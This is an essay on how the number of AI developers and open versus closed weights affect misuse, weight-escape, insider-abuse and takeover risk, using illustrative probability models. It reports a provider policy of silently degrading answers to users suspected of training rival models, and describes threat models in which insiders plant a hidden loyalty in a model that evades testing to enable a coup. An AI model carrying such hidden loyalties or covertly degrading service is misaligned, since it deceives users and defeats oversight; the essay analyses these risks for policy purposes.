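In a market with three developers and closed weights, only the leading company has the weights a month after it builds a new model. Its customers can send requests, but anyone who wants to misuse the model has to get past the company's filters and monitoring. After a year, all three companies probably have similar models, and nobody else does unless someone steals or leaks the weights. A company can stop a misuser by closing an account, and a government can stop everyone by writing to three companies. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everybody with one letter. The first thing to fail is probably a safeguard, because everyone who wants to misuse AI is trying to get around the same three sets of filters.

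If the three developers publish their weights, anyone can have them within a month. Repair is the first defense to fail, because the earlier illustration allowed two months just to find a flaw and write a patch. After a year, smaller models distilled from the originals may run on much cheaper machines. Hosting companies can refuse customers, but nobody can withdraw the copies. A government could do more before release, because only three companies decide whether to publish.

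Open weights still favour whoever has the most computing power, as Amodei argued. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, adds that unless computing power is public too, the ability to audit models returns to whoever owns the chips.

If there are 20 closed developers, perhaps two have the ability after a month and most have it after a year. Each can ban its own customers, but a banned customer can try the 19 other companies. The operator of the platform that Anthropic banned did much the same with biology questions. So safeguards fail first at the least careful company, and the other 19 can't make up for that.

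The market in late 2026 most closely resembles one with many developers that publish their model weights, although the strongest models are closed. If the leading developer keeps its weights private, only that developer and its customers have a new capability after a month. For hacking, AISI estimates that an open model catches up after four to seven months. After a year, there may be several such models from different countries. By then nobody can stop people from using them, and organisations that are slow to patch their software are breached first.

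A single country can't simply choose one of these markets, since foreign developers may publish what its own keep closed.

### One release is enough

The earlier calculation about recipes counted only deliberate releases, but a dangerous model can also escape its developer's control through a leak or a theft. Suppose each developer with such a model has an independent 5% chance of any of the three in a year. With n developers, the chance of at least one escape is

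P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

For three developers this is 14%, and for 20 it is 64%. Over five years the chances rise to 54% and 99%.

This assumes that every developer has the model from the first day. If developers get it at even intervals over a year, three developers have it for a combined 1.5 years during that year, and 20 have it for a combined ten. Using those totals in place of n gives 7% and 40% for the first year. The earlier, higher figures apply from the second year.

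The 5% figure is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real number. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts of catastrophic AI risk can't even list the large-scale harms whose probabilities they would need to estimate. We should therefore check how much the result depends on this assumption.

| Yearly chance for each developer | 3 developers | 20 developers |
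|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% |
| 20% | 49% | 99% |

Adding developers always increases the total risk in this calculation, but the care each one takes matters about as much. Cutting each of 20 developers' risk from 5% to 1% lowers the total to 18%, about the same as the 19% that would remain if 16 of them closed and the other four stayed at 5%.

### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful release doesn't require anyone to be greedy or careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which every member wants to do good and any member can act alone. Applied to AI, suppose that publishing a certain model has a true value V, which is negative if publication does more harm than good. Each of N developers estimates V with a random error and publishes if its estimate is positive. The chance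 that at least one publishes a harmful model is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(x) is the chance that an error is below x.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then wrongly thinks publication is beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one publishes is 40% with three developers, about 50% with four and 97% with 20. The average of 20 estimates would be much more accurate than a single estimate, but publication depends on the most optimistic developer, whose estimate is usually further from the truth when there are 20 developers than when there are three.

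The paper gives the example of the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than the knowledge would. Readers still had no plutonium, so this was more like publishing a recipe than publishing model weights. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

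When several developers can each publish a model, the one with the most favourable view of the release is the most likely to do so. To counter this "unilateralist's curse", developers could share their evidence before deciding, vote and respect the result, or obey a law that settles the matter. A developer that can't consult the others can require a higher estimate of the release's value before publishing. In a version of the model where good and bad releases are equally common, it should publish only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two developers, or 1 when there are four. National laws solve the problem only within a country, because the government with the most favourable view of a release is still the most likely to allow it.

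The strongest objection is historical, and Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession and argues that people who acted without permission have usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so much that a bias towards it may have helped.

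The mathematical model partly supports the critics. When publication would help (V = +1), one developer acting alone wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but all three do so only 0.4% of the time. For an ordinary open-weight model that helps hospitals and small companies, having many independent developers is an advantage. The unilateralist's curse is a serious problem mainly for the rare AI model that could do great and irreversible harm, and past leaks provide little evidence about such models.

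### Rules, shared mistakes and careless developers

The figure of 64% depends on 20 developers behaving alike and failing independently, which real developers won't do.

Rules that apply to every developer lower the risk most. If a law cut each developer's yearly risk to 1%, the total yearly risk would be 18% if the law reached all 20 developers, but 41% if it reached only 12 because the other eight were abroad.

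Shared mistakes can lower or raise the risk. Suppose all 20 developers use the same security software, and a flaw in it exposes all of them at once in 5% of years. The chance of at least one theft in a given year is then 5%, compared with 64% if each developer faced the same risk independently. All 20 models would be stolen in a bad year, but the shared flaw is still less dangerous overall because stealing a second, similar model adds little harm. Developers can also share an error of judgement. If a faulty safety test made every developer in the curse model overestimate the value of publishing by 1, each would publish half the time. Even with three developers, the chance of a harmful release would rise from 40% to 88%.

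Differences between developers may matter more than their number. Suppose 19 developers each have a 1% yearly chance of an escape and one has a 50% chance. The chance of at least one escape in a year is then 59%. Closing ten of the careful developers lowers it only to 54%, but making the careless one as careful as the rest lowers it to 18%. Merging three of the careful developers would also do very little for safety. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues sensibly reject policies that systematically disadvantage more cautious labs.

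The number of developers may also affect how careful each one is, as in the race model. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading companies to cut corners. If a crowded market raised each developer's risk from 5% to 10%, the combined risk from 20 developers would be 88%.

### One theft or one fault can reach everyone

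Consolidation leaves fewer copies of the best models' weights to guard. Every company that holds a copy, including customers and hosts, is another possible source of a leak. Weights can leak without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had given to early users, and researchers had leaked Meta's LLaMA the year before.

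Merging developers doesn't necessarily prevent theft. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note from a non-profit, considers what would happen if Western countries combined their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could afford better ones, probably with the government's help. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and start earlier. If it grew very large, it could even have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

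As a rough test, suppose three developers each have a 5% yearly risk of their weights escaping. The chance of at least one escape is 14%, so merging the developers makes an escape more likely only if the merged project's own risk exceeds 14%, nearly three times that of each original developer. That seems possible if a hostile state devotes its best spies to the merged project. Forethought suspects that a single project would do more to keep the weights from less capable thieves than from China, which also has a stronger motive.

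Theft of the leading model also does more harm in a consolidated market. If one project is a year ahead, the thief gets a model that no one but the leader can match. If 20 developers are about level, the stolen model is only about as capable as the other 19, which can help defend against it.

In its open letter, Microsoft argues that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year, a market with one supplier has a 5% chance of a fault that reaches every customer. With 20 equal suppliers, the chance of at least one fault rises to 64%, but a fault usually reaches only a twentieth of the customers, and they can switch to another supplier.

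On average, 5% of customers are exposed in both markets. Ordinary customers are still better off with 20 suppliers, because the whole economy is very unlikely to fail at once. The victims of misuse may be worse off, because an attacker looks for a supplier whose safeguards have failed rather than picking one at random.

### Abuse by the people in charge

A company that can monitor and restrict its users can also abuse that power. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives a small example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic had a policy that could silently make a model's answers worse if a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Affected users might have struggled to discover why their answers were poor. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticized it.

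Governments can abuse this control too. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) criticizes the American government for cutting its allies off from Fable 5 as a side effect of a domestic security decision. He argues that if frontier AI proves decisive, a country that can't rely on the United States has to build its own, whatever the cost. So a government that uses its control over a few companies too freely may lead other countries to create more frontier developers that it can't control.

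The worst case is a small group using AI to take over a country. People planning a coup have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who could refuse or warn others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. People inside an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty to themselves, which would go undetected in testing and take effect after the army had adopted the model. Or a few insiders could keep AI's best abilities in hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves.

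These scenarios assume AI much more capable and reliable than anything available in 2026, and nobody has attempted such a coup. They deserve attention because the usual safeguards, such as filters and account checks, protect the public from misuse by customers, but an executive or official with full access doesn't go through them. Forethought adds that hidden loyalties are easier to keep secret when few independent experts could find them, and that a sole developer has no competitor forcing it to sell its best system.

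### Should there be one national project?

The most extreme form of consolidation is a single project under government control. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. According to the discussion site SoylentNews, Sam Altman has said it might be better if a government built AGI, though he thought this unlikely. The site also relayed a report that the Defense Department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would have forced the company to accept the government's contracts.

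Supporters of public control have different reasons for it. The commission wanted to win a race. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take AI, which he calls a weapon of mass destruction, away from oligarchs. The Hindustan Times opinion column *AI wars* suggests that nationalisation could happen without a plan, because Washington may insist on a monopoly if the models become powerful enough.

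A single project would end the race between American companies, which is the strongest argument for it. It could also pool their chips, and if this put the United States further ahead of China, the project could slow down at the most dangerous stage without losing its lead. But China might pool its own resources in response, and a large bureaucracy might waste the advantage. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to order a pause.

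The argument against a single project is that it could concentrate power. It would have no domestic rival to expose its mistakes, less reason to sell its best systems and very close ties to the president. To limit its power, its founders could let private companies adapt and sell its models, and forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. But a government could abolish these rules once the project was powerful, whereas a competing company has to serve its customers to survive. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes as speculative the possibility that, if AI progress accelerated very rapidly, the first project to build AGI might determine what happens next for the whole world, and could share its power or keep it.

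Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but that it is probably bad on balance because it would concentrate power. The case for waiting to centralise is somewhat stronger than this conclusion suggests, because a government can merge several companies in an emergency much more easily than it can break up a project its own power depends on.

### Do competing developers check each other?

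Pluralists think several developers are safer than one because each can expose or counter the others. *ai centralization and the one ring* argues that having several projects would remove much of the worry about a single dominant one. Konwinski makes a similar argument about research. He says safety comes from error correction, so more researchers should be able to study frontier systems. He proposes a shared research organisation with computing power on the scale of the frontier companies, although he admits it couldn't match the largest budgets.

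A few rivals may be enough to detect a hidden loyalty in a developer's model. Suppose that each rival has an independent 30% chance of noticing it, and that each developer has a 5% chance per year of a model escaping.

| Developers | Chance that a rival notices the hidden loyalty | Yearly chance of an escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | 51% | 14% |
| 5 | 76% | 23% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 64% |

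The first four rivals provide most of the protection against insiders, while the risk of an escape keeps growing with each additional developer. With these numbers, about five developers looks better than one or 20, but different numbers would give a different answer. Rivals can also find a hidden loyalty only if they can examine the model closely. Independent evaluators inside each company could look for hidden loyalties too, and a government would then need fewer rivals to get the same protection.

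The argument for having many developers is strongest for abuses that rivals can expose or undo. If one company's model finds flaws in widely used software, another company's model can help repair them. If an executive builds a hidden loyalty into a model, an outsider can publish the evidence. But 20 responsible developers can't undo the release of a model that helps someone start a pandemic, since a vaccine would take months even if all 20 worked on it.

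Much of the disagreement about market structure depends on which danger people fear more. Publishing a model's weights gives universities, small countries and opposition parties some of the abilities of those in power, which makes a takeover harder, but it also gives those abilities to terrorists. Someone who mainly fears a coup therefore has good reason to prefer many developers and open weights, while someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic has good reason to prefer a few developers that keep their weights private.

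### The four markets compared

In the table below, "measured" entries rest on data or a documented event, "modelled" entries on calculations with assumed numbers, and "argued" entries on reasoning alone. The calculations assume three or 20 developers and the 60 government evaluators from the earlier example. Only three of the 16 entries are measured, partly because most of the markets in the table don't exist.

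| Market | Oversight cost | Spread of misuse | Abuse by insiders | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers, closed weights | Low: 20 evaluators for each developer (modelled) | Slow: 14% yearly chance of an escape (modelled) | Highest risk, because few outsiders could notice (argued) | Low: one order cut off two leading models in June 2026 (measured) |
| Few developers, published weights | Low before release: 20 evaluators for each developer (modelled) | Immediate: attackers have the model before the first patch (modelled) | Lower risk, though owners of chips can run far more copies (argued) | Mixed: users keep their copies, but all depend on three developers' designs (argued) |
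| Many developers, closed weights | High: three evaluators for each developer (modelled) | Faster: 64% yearly chance of an escape once all 20 have the ability (modelled) | Lower risk: 19 rivals could notice (modelled) | High for customers, who can change supplier (argued) |
| Many developers, published weights | High: only one of 37 open-weight model families met a proposed set of evaluation practices (measured) | Fast: open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking (measured) | Lowest risk, because outsiders have similar models (argued) | High against outages, low against attacks that defenders can't repair (argued) |
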